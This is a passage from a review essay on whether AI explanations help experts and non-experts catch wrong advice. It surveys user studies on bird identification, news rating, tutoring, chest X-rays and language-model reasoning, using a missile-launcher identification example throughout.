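That agreement probably explains much of the inattention. Participants made their final choice in about half the time when the system's answer matched theirs than when it differed, and they almost never abandoned a matching choice. An operator who wrongly guesses "launcher" and sees the same word on the screen is therefore unlikely to study the shape on the roof. This can happen to experts too, but it will happen more often to people who guess, because someone guessing between two answers will agree with about half of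 the system's errors.

Short glances didn't seem to harm accuracy. Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, and those that took more than twenty seconds were right 66.8% of the time, perhaps because people lingered over difficult cases. Accuracy rose from 65.5% before the suggestion to 72.3% after it. Spillner and colleagues conclude that participants must have picked up something useful even at a glance. But participants could have gained as much without reading the explanations, since following every suggestion would have made them right 73% of the time.

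The study doesn't show that non-experts look less carefully than experts. None of the participants worked in student support, and how much they thought they knew about the subject had no measurable effect on the time they took.

### Understanding what it leaves out

Someone who reads an explanation also has to recognise what they can't infer from it. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants saw predictions of a person's risk of chronic disease. These came from simple models that a specialist can read directly, so the researchers could be sure that the explanations were faithful. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it settled and one that it left open, for which the right answer was "cannot infer from the explanation".

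When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, people were right 85% of the time with a chart of how the prediction changed as two measurements varied, 68% with a bar chart of how important each measurement was, 53% with a counterfactual, and 50% with the model itself. They did much worse when the explanation didn't give enough information, with a best result of 39%, for counterfactuals. The two charts they had understood best were among the explanations they over-interpreted most.

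For example, the bar chart showed how much the model relied on each measurement overall, but not whether a high value raised or lowered the risk. Participants inferred a direction anyway. The other chart displayed two measurements that the researchers had picked at random, and participants tended to assume these were the most important. An operator could easily make a similar mistake with the truck, concluding from the heat map that shapes like the highlighted one usually indicate launchers, or that the system would have classified the truck as a lorry if the roof had been bare, although the heat map establishes neither.

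With the bar chart and the model itself, participants who read too much into the explanation were also more confident than those who recognised its limits. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named a related effect the illusion of explanatory depth, after finding that people who thought they understood everyday devices such as zips rated their understanding lower after trying to explain how the devices worked. Xuan and colleagues cite an experiment by Michael Chromik and others that found the illusion in readers of feature attributions, who drew conclusions about a whole system from explanations of single decisions.

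Better-educated participants did somewhat better on both kinds of statement, so some of these errors may be open to teaching.

### Comparing it with something known

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. In the paper's main example, a system claims that there is a way through a maze and highlights a route. A person can then check the claim by following the line to see whether it crosses a wall, instead of having to solve the maze themselves.

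Fok compares this to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring may take an exhaustive search, but anyone can check a finished one by looking at each connection once. Computer scientists call the finished colouring a certificate. The highlighted route is a certificate for the maze, and the time to check it grows only with its length.

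A person can use a certificate to check an answer however the system reached it. An open route through a maze shows that the maze can be solved, even if a separate program drew the route afterwards. Fok therefore considers faithfulness largely irrelevant to individual decisions, though useful to developers looking for faults. This argument is convincing for mazes but less so for the truck, because the operator cannot confirm the label directly and might reasonably want to know what it was based on.

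Even in a maze, a highlighted route can only prove that there is a way through. If the route runs into a wall, that route is wrong, but there may be another. If the system claims that there is no way through, it has no route for a person to check.

The untrained operator can trace the shape highlighted on the truck by the heat map as easily as a route through a maze. But to verify the label, the operator would have to know that the shape is a launch rail and that only launchers carry one, and neither fact is on the screen. A maze shows all its walls and gaps, and everyone knows that a route can't pass through a wall. An image analyst knows the missing facts about vehicles, so the same heat map brings the analyst closer to a verified answer. Fok accepts that verification is a matter of degree and depends on the person as well as the task and the explanation.

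To support the theory, Fok sorted 29 results from earlier experiments. In 24 of them, the explanation did not allow people to verify the answer. In 21 of those 24, the person and the system together did no better than the better of the two alone. In the other three, they did better together, but they also did so when the person saw only a recommendation and a confidence score. In all five results with verifiable explanations, including those from mazes and trivia questions, the person and the system did better together than either did alone.

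The split is very clean, but Fok sorted the explanations after the results were known, and some of the choices are debatable. For instance, Fok counts a written reason as verifiable for a trivia question but not for a logic problem. Predicting the results of new experiments would be a stronger test.

### What checking costs

Checking also takes effort, and people may decide that it isn't worth it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance often results from such a choice, though people may not make it consciously. A person can accept the advice with no effort, do the task alone, or check the advice using the explanation. On this account, people are more likely to check when it takes little effort compared with doing the task, and when a correct answer matters more to them.

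Researchers ran five experiments with 731 participants to test when explanations reduce overreliance on AI. Participants looked for the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, they accepted wrong advice about as often with an explanation as without one. In harder mazes, where the explanation saved more work, they accepted wrong advice less often when they had an explanation. Two further experiments varied how difficult the explanation was to follow, and easier explanations reduced overreliance more. In the fourth, people accepted less wrong advice when they could earn more for a correct answer. In the fifth, participants placed a higher monetary value on explanations when the explanations were easy to understand and when the maze was hard.

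These results seem to contradict an influential earlier study, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which used three datasets on which the AI was about as accurate as people. People and AI did better together than either did alone, but explanations did not increase the improvement. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, and did not help them tell which recommendations were right.

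Differences in how much the explanations helped people check an answer can reconcile the two studies. In one task, Bansal and colleagues asked participants to judge whether a text was positive or negative, and the explanation highlighted influential words. A few highlighted words cannot prove what the whole text says, and reading the text takes little time anyway. In another task, participants answered logic questions from the admission test for US law schools, with written reasons for the suggested answer. To check those reasons, they had to read the passage and think through the argument, which is most of the work of answering the question. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that people have little reason to check when checking takes about as much effort as doing the task. In a difficult maze, however, people can quickly check a suggested route instead of searching a long time for one.

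This accounts for the missing benefit, but not for why participants accepted advice more often. If they had ignored the explanations, they would have accepted it as often as before. So the explanations must also have made the advice more persuasive, for reasons unrelated to checking it.

The cost-benefit account also assumes that effort will eventually produce an answer. Suppose that a recommendation is wrong with probability p, that a check would reveal the error with probability q, and that an undetected error costs L. If checking never leads someone to reject right advice, it is worth an effort of c when

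p × q × L > c

If one recommendation in ten is wrong, each error causes a loss of 100 units, and checking catches nine errors out of ten, then checking is worth up to 9 units of effort. An operator who can't tell a launch rail from a crane has almost no chance of catching an error, so checking is worth almost nothing. Higher pay, or a reminder of what is at stake, makes errors matter more and should make people trace more routes through mazes. It does little for the operator, who wouldn't spot more errors by studying the heat map for longer. For the same reason, prompts that force people to reflect can only help if reflection enables them to spot errors.

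Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found that explanations helped people less as the task got harder. Their 200 participants read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options, including physician and surgeon. A model suggested an answer, and about half the participants also saw which words had influenced it. The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they classified the same biographies without help. On easy biographies, participants who saw the highlighted words accepted wrong advice less often than those who didn't, but this benefit disappeared for the hardest biographies.

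"Difficult" has a different meaning in each study. A difficult maze is long and has many dead ends, but it is easy to see whether each step of a highlighted route is open or blocked. A difficult biography fits more than one profession, though it needn't be longer than an easy one, and highlighting the word "patients" would not help anyone decide between a physician and a surgeon. The truck is similarly difficult for an untrained operator, who cannot decide between the possible readings of the shape however long they look.

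But the evidence from the biographies is fairly weak. The difference between easy and hard cases only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.039), and the researchers found no significant differences when they compared the groups separately at each level of difficulty, using decisions without AI as the baseline. They also analysed only cases in which the advice was wrong, so the results would have looked the same if the highlighted words had made people more reluctant to accept any advice on easy biographies.

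### When people have nothing to compare with

In *Explaining the Unexplainable*, Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish how complex a task is from how easily a person can assess the result. A maze can be complex, but its solution is easy to assess. Choosing a chess move is also complex, and a weak player will find it hard to assess whether the move is good.

Their experiment deliberately used tasks of the second kind. Each of the 162 participants judged eight cases about a person's risk of a stroke, whether it would rain the next day, or whether water was safe to drink. A system called SAL3 advised them, but its predictions were random, and the researchers selected cases so that half the predictions were right. For one group, another program searched the real data for similar cases and used them to justify the prediction. One explanation was that 86.36% of people with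 similar values were at low risk of a stroke. If fewer than 60% of the similar cases supported a prediction, the program wrote a counterfactual instead, because a low percentage would have been less persuasive. The percentages came from real data but had nothing to do with how SAL3 made its predictions.

When SAL3 disagreed with a participant's first answer, the odds that the participant would switch were 2.18 times as high with an explanation as without one. This estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 4.56) and combines right and wrong predictions. Participants who saw explanations were also more confident in their final answers and reported more trust in the system. Nothing about SAL3 justified these differences, because its predictions were random.

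Participants were also much more confident in their final answer when SAL3 agreed with their first one. This effect was larger than the effect of the explanations, even though SAL3 was no more accurate than a coin toss. Participants had no independent way to assess an answer, so they seem to have treated the system's agreement as confirmation. A non-expert looking at the truck may do the same, checking a weak guess and the system's answer against each other.

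### Acting on a mismatch

If the untrained operator notices the highlighted shape and thinks it looks more like a crane than a launch rail, they have to decide whether they or the system is wrong.

If the system is right about 80% of trucks and the operator, working alone, is right about 55%, the operator should usually defer to the system when they disagree. There are only two possible answers, so one of them must be right. If their mistakes are independent, only the system is right in 0.80 × 0.45 = 36% of all cases, and only the operator is right in 0.20 × 0.55 = 11%. The system is therefore right in 36 of every 47 disagreements, or 77%. However, an operator who always defers will never correct the system's errors. For an analyst who is right 95% of the time, the corresponding figures are 4% and 19%, so the system is right in only 17% of disagreements and the analyst should usually overrule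 it.

An explanation would have to help the operator pick out the 11% of cases in which their doubts are justified. In the study by Spillner and colleagues, participants who disagreed with the system switched to its answer in 48% of cases when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. They had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but these figures include the group that saw no explanations. Among participants without previous experience of AI, those who saw written explanations switched in 76.7% of cases when the system was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. These exact figures matter less than the overall pattern because they come from an exploratory breakdown into small groups, but people again seem to have been persuaded without distinguishing much between right and wrong answers.

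*Unveiling the hidden layer*, a 2026 article by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues in *Decision Support Systems*, suggests how an explanation could aid and weaken scrutiny at the same time. The researchers asked 200 people whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. They designed the AI's advice to be wrong half the time, and showed about half the participants SHAP explanations as well. Afterwards, all participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed, and how responsible they considered it for the outcome.

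The researchers then estimated how these ratings were related to wrong switches, in which a participant gave up a right answer for wrong advice. Among people with similar views of the AI's competence and responsibility, those who found it more transparent made fewer wrong switches (a coefficient of −0.255). But people who found the AI transparent also tended to trust its competence more and to hold it more responsible, and both of these went with more wrong switches. Multiplying the coefficients along each path gives

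through trust: 0.796 × 0.265 = 0.211

through responsibility: 0.664 × 0.327 = 0.217

overall: −0.255 + 0.211 + 0.217 = 0.173

People who found the AI more transparent made more wrong switches on balance. They also made more right switches, with an almost identical overall coefficient of 0.174. Like the participants in Bansal and colleagues' study, they were more willing to accept both right and wrong advice. Matschak and colleagues reason that people who hold the AI responsible for a decision feel less need to justify it themselves, so they put less effort into checking.

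The experiment can't establish that this happened. The researchers assigned explanations at random, but not trust or feelings of responsibility, and they measured both only after the task. Participants who had often followed the AI may have rated it competent as a way to make sense of their own behaviour. The correlation between seeing explanations and making wrong switches was 0.105, which could easily arise by chance in a group of 200.

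## What experts and non-experts do with the same explanation

If checking an explanation takes domain expertise, experts and non-experts should respond differently to the same one. People who expect a difference tend to predict one of three things: that explanations help non-experts most, because they have the most to gain; that experts catch more bad explanations; or that experts gain little, because they ignore advice. Deciding between these predictions requires separate figures for the gains from correct advice and the losses from incorrect advice, not just overall accuracy. Several well-known experiments don't provide those figures.

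### Birds

Morrison and colleagues asked 136 people to identify birds in photographs. They recruited mainly people with some interest in nature, then used a test to divide them into 83 experts, who scored 84% on average, and 53 non-experts, who scored 39%. For each of twelve photographs, participants named the species, saw an AI system's answer with an explanation, and could then change their own answer. The AI was wrong about six of the twelve.

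Some participants read a short description of the bird's plumage written by a language model. Others saw the three training images that most resembled the bird. The researchers included explanations that were themselves wrong. A description might give a species a grey head that it doesn't have, or at least two of the three images might show a different species from the one the AI named.

| | Alone | With AI and explanation |
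|---|---|---|
| Experts, descriptions | 48.2% | 56.9% |
| Experts, example images | 45.8% | 55.4% |
| Non-experts, descriptions | 6.3% | 45.8% |
| Non-experts, example images | 8.3% | 43.0% |

The non-experts made their large gain mostly by following the AI's suggestions, which brought them close to the 50% accuracy of the AI alone. Only the experts did better than the AI, which takes some ability to reject its mistakes.

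When the AI contradicted a correct answer, experts who saw images kept their answer in 57% of cases if the images didn't match the AI's suggestion, but in only 29% if they did. The matching images were genuine photographs of the species the AI had named, and they resembled the bird in question, so they made the wrong answer look plausible. An image analyst could have the same trouble if an AI mistook a lorry for a launcher and showed it beside the three launchers that most resemble it.

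The 57% probably overstates the experts' skill at spotting bad explanations, because a mismatch between the AI's answer and its explanation sometimes revealed the right answer. In one case the AI mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler, but all three images in its explanation showed Tennessee warblers. An expert who had already answered "Tennessee warbler" then saw three pictures supporting that answer. With written descriptions, experts kept their right answers about as often whether the description was true or false.

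The experiment shows little about how non-experts handle wrong advice. They gave up right answers more often than experts did, but they had very few. The 28 non-experts who read descriptions got 21 of their 336 first answers right, and the AI was also right about some of those birds.

Non-experts did notice mismatched images. When the AI was right and they had been wrong, they switched to its answer 26 percentage points less often if the images didn't match. For experts, the difference was 16 points, which could be chance (p = 0.10). People don't need to know about birds to see that three pictures show three different ones. But the AI's answer was right in these cases, so the non-experts' suspicion hurt them. Their overall accuracy was 49.3% with matching images and 36.7% with mismatched ones.

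The tone of the explanations had no measurable effect on how much participants relied on the AI, whether the wording was "definitely" or "might be". One participant wanted the more assertive wording when they "didn't know anything about the topic in question" and so couldn't check the explanation.

*Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) adds that the effect of each type of explanation depends on cognitive style, meaning whether a person deals more easily with words or pictures. Like the earlier study, it had 136 participants identify birds. They are apparently the same people, so it isn't an independent repeat of the earlier result.

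### News and tutoring

In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) asked 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists to judge how truthful eight news articles were. Participants first decided alone, then saw a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. Two of the eight ratings were wrong. One group saw only the ratings, another also saw highlighted passages and a readability score, and a third read a written justification. The researchers took the justifications from human fact-checkers and describe them as an idealised version of what a future system might write.

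The crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 73% to 82%, above the AI's 75%. The journalists' accuracy went from 88% to 89%. Among participants who read justifications, crowdworkers and journalists no longer differed by a statistically significant amount, but only ten journalists were in that group, so this is weak evidence that the crowdworkers had caught up.

If the crowdworkers did catch up, it may be because the justifications contained outside facts. A lay reader can learn from a fact-checker's summary that a quotation is invented, which a journalist might have known or looked up. If the summary is true, it gives the lay reader some of the missing expertise, which the heat map on the truck does not.

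On the two wrongly rated articles, both groups followed the AI less than on the other articles, and journalists followed it much less than crowdworkers. The researchers had chosen clear-cut articles for the wrong ratings so that participants had a fair chance of noticing the errors. They conclude that written justifications led to overreliance, especially among crowdworkers. But their main comparison of the two groups on these articles combines all three displays, so it can't show how much the justifications contributed.

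*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), an experiment on tutoring, shows more clearly how people respond to right and wrong advice. The participants were 47 trained tutors and 48 members of an online panel. After a short lesson on effective praise, which credits a student's effort on something specific, they judged whether tutors' comments to students met the standard. The language model GPT-4 advised them and was wrong in 20% of cases. In some rounds participants saw only its verdict, and in others they also saw highlighted phrases, written reasons, or both.

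Because there were only two possible answers, the reported error rates are enough to calculate discrimination (d') and acceptance bias (c). "Accepted" here includes cases where the participant would have given the same answer anyway.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct answers | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors, verdict only | 79.4% | 66.0% | 70.3% | 0.41 | −0.62 |
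| Panel members, verdict only | 86.6% | 75.5% | 74.2% | 0.42 | −0.90 |
| Tutors, written reasons | 84.4% | 75.0% | 72.6% | 0.34 | −0.84 |
| Panel members, written reasons | 88.5% | 79.7% | 74.8% | 0.37 | −1.02 |

Tutors and panel members were almost equally bad at telling right advice from wrong. The panel members were more accurate because they accepted GPT-4's advice more readily, and it was usually right. Written reasons made both groups more likely to accept advice. Across the experiment, this increase was significant for both wrong and right advice, but reasons had no significant effect on accuracy. Tutors spent about 6 seconds on a comment when they saw only the verdict and about 10 when they also saw reasons.

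Without AI, the tutors were right 69.6% of the time and the panel members 71.4%, so Chen and colleagues' description of the tutors as experts who trusted the AI too little is doubtful. The lesson at the start may have taught everyone the same rules, and the tutors were young, with an average age of 22. They had the job and the training, but no measurable expertise on this task. Their scepticism still led them to reject right advice as well as wrong.

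### Doctors and X-rays

In medicine, researchers have compared experts with other professionals. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 106 radiologists and 117 physicians from internal and emergency medicine reviewed eight chest X-rays. Internal and emergency physicians often look at chest X-rays but have little formal training in reading them. Every case came with a proposed diagnosis, and half the cases also had arrows pointing to the area of the X-ray that the diagnosis was based on. A senior radiologist had prepared the diagnoses and arrows, but the researchers told some participants that this advice came from an AI and the others that it came from an experienced colleague.

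When arrows explained the advice, physicians from other specialties were right 5.66 percentage points more often (p = 0.042) and radiologists 3.41 points more often (p = 0.120). With arrows that supposedly came from an AI, the non-radiologists were right 86.8% of the time, close to the 88.0% that radiologists achieved with a colleague's advice and no arrows. The paper concludes that non-experts benefit considerably from correct advice with an explanation.

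All of the advice was correct, and participants answered by saying whether they agreed with the proposed diagnosis, so "accuracy" was the share of advice they accepted. A doctor who agreed with everything without opening the X-ray would have scored 100%. The arrows may have helped the physicians see the disease, or they may have made the advice more convincing. The experiment can't show which, and it also can't show whether the arrows do harm when the advice is wrong. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments with incorrect advice.

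*Do as AI say* (2021), an earlier experiment by the same team, included wrong advice. Among physicians from internal and emergency medicine, 41.7% gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, and 17.3% never did. Among radiologists, who are trained to read this kind of image, the figures were 27.5% and 28.3%, so expertise helped but many specialists still missed every error. Each participant saw only a few wrong recommendations, so "every time" covers very few decisions. The advice also came without arrows, so neither experiment tested an explanation attached to wrong advice, which is the combination that matters most for the operator with the truck.

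Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested that combination in a randomised study published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. They showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants short case histories of patients with acute breathing failure, and asked them how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Some of the AI advice came from deliberately biased models, one of which tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the participants also saw heat maps on the patients' X-rays.

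| | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased models, a difference well within chance. This should have been a favourable test for explanations, because the heat maps for the biased models highlighted areas with no bearing on the diagnosis, and people who treat pneumonia know roughly where in a chest to look for it. But the study didn't compare levels of expertise in reading X-rays, so it can't show whether radiologists would have used the maps better.

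In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) examined the quality of explanations more closely. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had some training in chest X-rays, but most were not radiologists. Each judged 80 images with AI advice that was wrong 30% of the time. The advice came alone, with a heat map, with a written explanation, or with both. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was factually correct.

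Overall accuracy hardly differed between the four displays, but differences appeared when the researchers separated right advice from wrong. When the advice was wrong, participants who read a written explanation were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. If the wrong advice came with a mostly true text, they were about 10 points more likely to agree with it than if they saw no explanation. When the advice was right but the text was mostly false, they were 6.6 points more accurate than with a heat map of similarly poor quality. The written explanations seem to have made participants more willing to agree with the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

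Heat maps had a different effect. They reduced accuracy by 4.9 points when their quality didn't match that of the advice, for example when a good map accompanied a wrong diagnosis. When the quality did match, heat maps and text together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation. So people with moderate training could benefit from a visual explanation, as long as good explanations accompanied good advice. A doctor using the system doesn't know whether they do. Kayser and colleagues also selected explanations to cover the range of quality evenly, so their results don't show how often explanations and advice would match in a hospital.

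Participants ranked written explanations highest and heat maps lowest. They also thought the model was less accurate when it came with heat maps than when it came with text, although the underlying model was the same.

### Whether non-experts gain the most

The experiments that compare levels of expertise differ in whether some of the advice was wrong and whether some participants received the same advice without an explanation. These differences determine what each experiment can show.

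| | More expert group | Less expert group | Wrong advice | Advice without explanation for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morrison and colleagues | Birders with high test scores | Birders with low test scores | 50% | No |
| Schmitt and colleagues | Journalists | Crowdworkers | 25% | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | Trained tutors | Online panel | 20% | Yes |
| *Do as AI say* | Radiologists | Other physicians | Some | No arrows in any case |
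| Gaube and colleagues | Radiologists | Other physicians | None | Yes |

Non-experts often gain more than experts from an AI system as a whole, as they did in the bird and news experiments. This is to be expected when the system is more accurate than they are, and it doesn't show that the explanations helped. Everyone in the bird experiment who saw advice also saw an explanation, so the rise from 6% to 46% could have come entirely from the AI's answers.

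The X-ray experiment with arrows isolates the effect of the explanation, but it gives only weak evidence that the effect differs between physicians and radiologists. The physicians gained 2.25 points more than the radiologists, but the reported p-values imply a standard error of about 3.5 points for that difference, so it could easily be chance. A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other does not prove that the groups differ. The radiologists also had less room to improve, and on the hardest case the arrows seemed to help them substantially as well.

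Suppose the arrows do make physicians accept 5.66% more of the advice, right or wrong. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, then out of every 100 recommendations, physicians will accept about 5.1 more right ones and about 0.6 more wrong ones. This does more good than harm unless accepting a wrong recommendation is more than nine times as harmful as rejecting a right one, which it won't be in many routine cases. But the benefit would shrink if the system were used on images it handles badly.

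The written justifications in the news experiment provide the best evidence that an explanation can help lay people more than experts. They also came closest to teaching readers something about the subject. In the tutoring experiment, where everyone had already learned the rules, GPT-4's reasons did not significantly improve accuracy for either group.

### Whether experts catch more bad explanations

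Experts catch more bad advice than non-experts. Bird experts kept their correct answers more often than non-experts, journalists followed wrong ratings less than crowdworkers, and radiologists were less likely than other physicians to accept all the wrong diagnoses. The tutors accepted less wrong advice than the panel members, but also less correct advice.

Experts may catch the errors without examining the explanations. An ornithologist who knows the bird can reject a wrong name without reading the description beside it. This would explain why true and false descriptions made so little difference to the experts' self-reliance. It would also fit the finding in *Do as AI say* that radiologists outperformed other physicians when given wrong advice with no arrows to examine.

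The example images are the main exception, but they can mislead as well as help. Experts who took a mismatch as a warning would also have taken a match as reassurance, and in the bird experiment the match misled them in 71% of the cases in which they had been right and the AI wrong. Kayser and colleagues found the same danger with medical text, where true statements made a wrong diagnosis more convincing. If the AI mislabeled the truck, its written explanation might include the true statements that the truck has four axles and is parked under trees. An expert could confirm both and still have to decide whether they justify the label.

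Non-experts are in a worse position than experts because, even when they notice a fault in an explanation, they may not know the right answer. They can notice that three pictures don't match or that a text contradicts itself, but in the bird experiment they could reject the AI's answer and still have no idea what the bird was.

### Whether experts ignore advice

Some experts are reluctant to take advice from machines. In *Do as AI say*, radiologists rated advice lower when they believed it came from an AI. In the later X-ray experiment, where all the advice was right, radiologists showed no such aversion and reported more confidence in their diagnosis when the advice supposedly came from an AI. Gaube and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI make mistakes may have made the earlier participants wary of its advice.

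Nor did experts generally refuse to change their minds. The bird experts improved by about 9 points. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% when a heat map accompanied the predictions. The last step was not statistically significant. These specialists used the advice and gained from it, but got little more from the explanation. (They worked through the three conditions in that order, so practice may account for part of the improvement.)

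The AI was less accurate than the journalists, which explains their tiny gain more simply than stubbornness does. If people and the AI made their mistakes independently, the AI would have been right in 75% of the 12% of cases that journalists got wrong, so they could gain at most 9 percentage points by following it. It would have been wrong in 25% of the 88% that they got right, so they could lose up to 22 points. A journalist would therefore be sensible to mostly disregard such a system. Crowdworkers, who were right 73% of the time alone, could gain about 20 points and lose about 18.

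An expert who accepts the AI's few good corrections and rejects its many bad ones may be using the advice very well and still improve by only a point or two. A small gain therefore doesn't prove that experts ignore advice.

### What "expert" means in these studies

The word "non-expert" covers people with very different abilities. Morrison and colleagues tested participants' knowledge of birds. Schmitt and colleagues classified participants by profession, and Chen and colleagues by training, which was unrelated to their unaided accuracy. The "non-experts" in the X-ray studies are qualified doctors who know anatomy, can interpret a patient's history, and have seen many X-rays. Non-experts in the bird experiment could identify about one bird in fourteen without help.

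These differences make it risky to combine the results into a general rule about expertise. An emergency physician would count as an expert compared with a crowdworker. A person's ability to check advice depends on how well they perform the particular task alone and whether they make mistakes on different cases than the system does. A job title is only a rough guide to either. Self-assessment may also be a poor guide, since crowdworkers who rated their own media literacy highly were no better at judging articles without AI than those who rated it low.

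The doctor outside their specialty is still a close civilian parallel to a trained officer who has to judge an unfamiliar kind of intelligence. An artillery officer may know how an enemy uses missile launchers, where they are likely to be and what an attack would achieve, but may never have learned what a launcher looks like from above. Similarly, an emergency physician knows how pneumonia develops and is treated, but lacks a radiologist's trained eye. Both have relevant knowledge, professional standing and responsibility for the outcome, and both may have to decide when no specialist is available. Hospitals, for example, commonly leave X-rays to non-radiologists at night and at weekends. Crowdworkers judging hotel reviews share none of this with the officer, and cadets, whom later experiments compare with the public, share only part of it.

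Background knowledge can help users catch errors. A physician may reject a diagnosis because it doesn't fit the patient's symptoms, and an officer may doubt a label that identifies a vehicle as a launcher because the road couldn't carry one. Background knowledge can also make a wrong label more believable, for example if the officer expects launchers in the area.

The parallel is weaker in other respects. Physicians who misread an X-ray have some chance to learn from the error, because a radiologist's report may correct them or the patient may fail to improve. An officer may never find out what was on the truck. Armies also use camouflage and decoys, which have no equivalent in disease. Both differences suggest that officers would find wrong advice at least as hard to catch as did the physicians in *Do as AI say*, about four in ten of whom caught none of it.

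## Explanations written by language models

In the tutoring and X-ray experiments, written reasons made people more willing to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong. Language models can now write such reasons for almost any recommendation, in fluent prose with specialist vocabulary.

A method such as LIME has to run the system to produce a heat map, but a language model can justify any answer without access to the system it is explaining. If an operator asks why a truck was identified as a missile launcher, the model may describe a launch rail. If the same truck was identified as a lorry, the model may instead describe a folded crane, and the two explanations could be equally well written.

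Someone who can write clearly about launch rails, using the right terms, usually knows something about launchers, so readers have good reason to treat this style as a sign of a person's competence. A language model writes this way whether or not its answer is right. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that people who read a model's default explanations overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations also made people more confident, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

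How far a convincing text should change a reader's mind depends on how often right and wrong answers come with one:

odds after reading = odds before × (share of right answers with a convincing text ÷ share of wrong answers with a convincing text)

Suppose a system gets 80 out of 100 answers right, and a reader finds its explanations convincing for 95% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. The reader then finds 94 explanations convincing, and 76 of them accompany right answers. A convincing explanation therefore raises the probability that an answer is right from 80% to only about 81%, so the reader would be mistaken to feel much surer. An unconvincing explanation is more informative. Four of the six accompany right answers, so it lowers the probability to about 67%.

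### Judging answers that readers cannot check

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how well high-school graduates could judge a language model's answers to problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. The participants had studied mathematics, physics and chemistry at school, so they could follow an explanation, but most of the problems were too hard for them. Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly.

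The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answers. Another also read DeepSeek-R1's complete reasoning trace, and a third read a short summary of the trace by a different model. For the fourth group, a model was given the problem and the answer and told to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong. For the last group, the same model wrote reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect. The acceptance rates can be used to calculate discrimination (d') and acceptance bias (c).

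| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

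Elsewhere the paper gives slightly different totals, perhaps because they leave out a few participants. These consist of accuracy, A, and the share of right answers accepted, H. Since half the answers were wrong, A = (H + 1 − F) / 2, where F is the share of wrong answers accepted, and so

F = 1 + H − 2A

For the group that saw only answers, F = 1 + 0.609 − 2 × 0.538 = 0.533. The five groups, in table order, accepted about 53%, 58%, 55%, 52% and 47% of wrong answers, with d' values of 0.19, 0.46, 0.58, 0.32 and 0.54. Both sets of figures give the same ranking by d'.

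Participants who saw no explanation could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Those who read arguments for and against an answer accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, while their overall willingness to accept answers hardly changed. The one-sided justification made participants more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, but it increased acceptance of right answers more.

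Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that only two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, or their description of reasoning traces as "persuasive but not informative". People who read the traces judged answers as accurately as those who read two-sided arguments, and their d', a measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones, was slightly higher. They also accepted far more right answers than the group with no explanation, and no more wrong ones. People who read summaries accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, a pattern that the paper attributes to two-sided arguments alone.

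Two-sided arguments still have an advantage when accepting a wrong answer is very harmful. Readers accepted wrong answers about 7 percentage points less often with two-sided arguments than with the traces, but they also accepted right answers about 7 points less often. They were more cautious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

All of these differences are uncertain. Even if every judgement were independent, each d' would have a standard error of about 0.18. The gain from traces or two-sided arguments, about 0.4, is only one and a half times its standard error.

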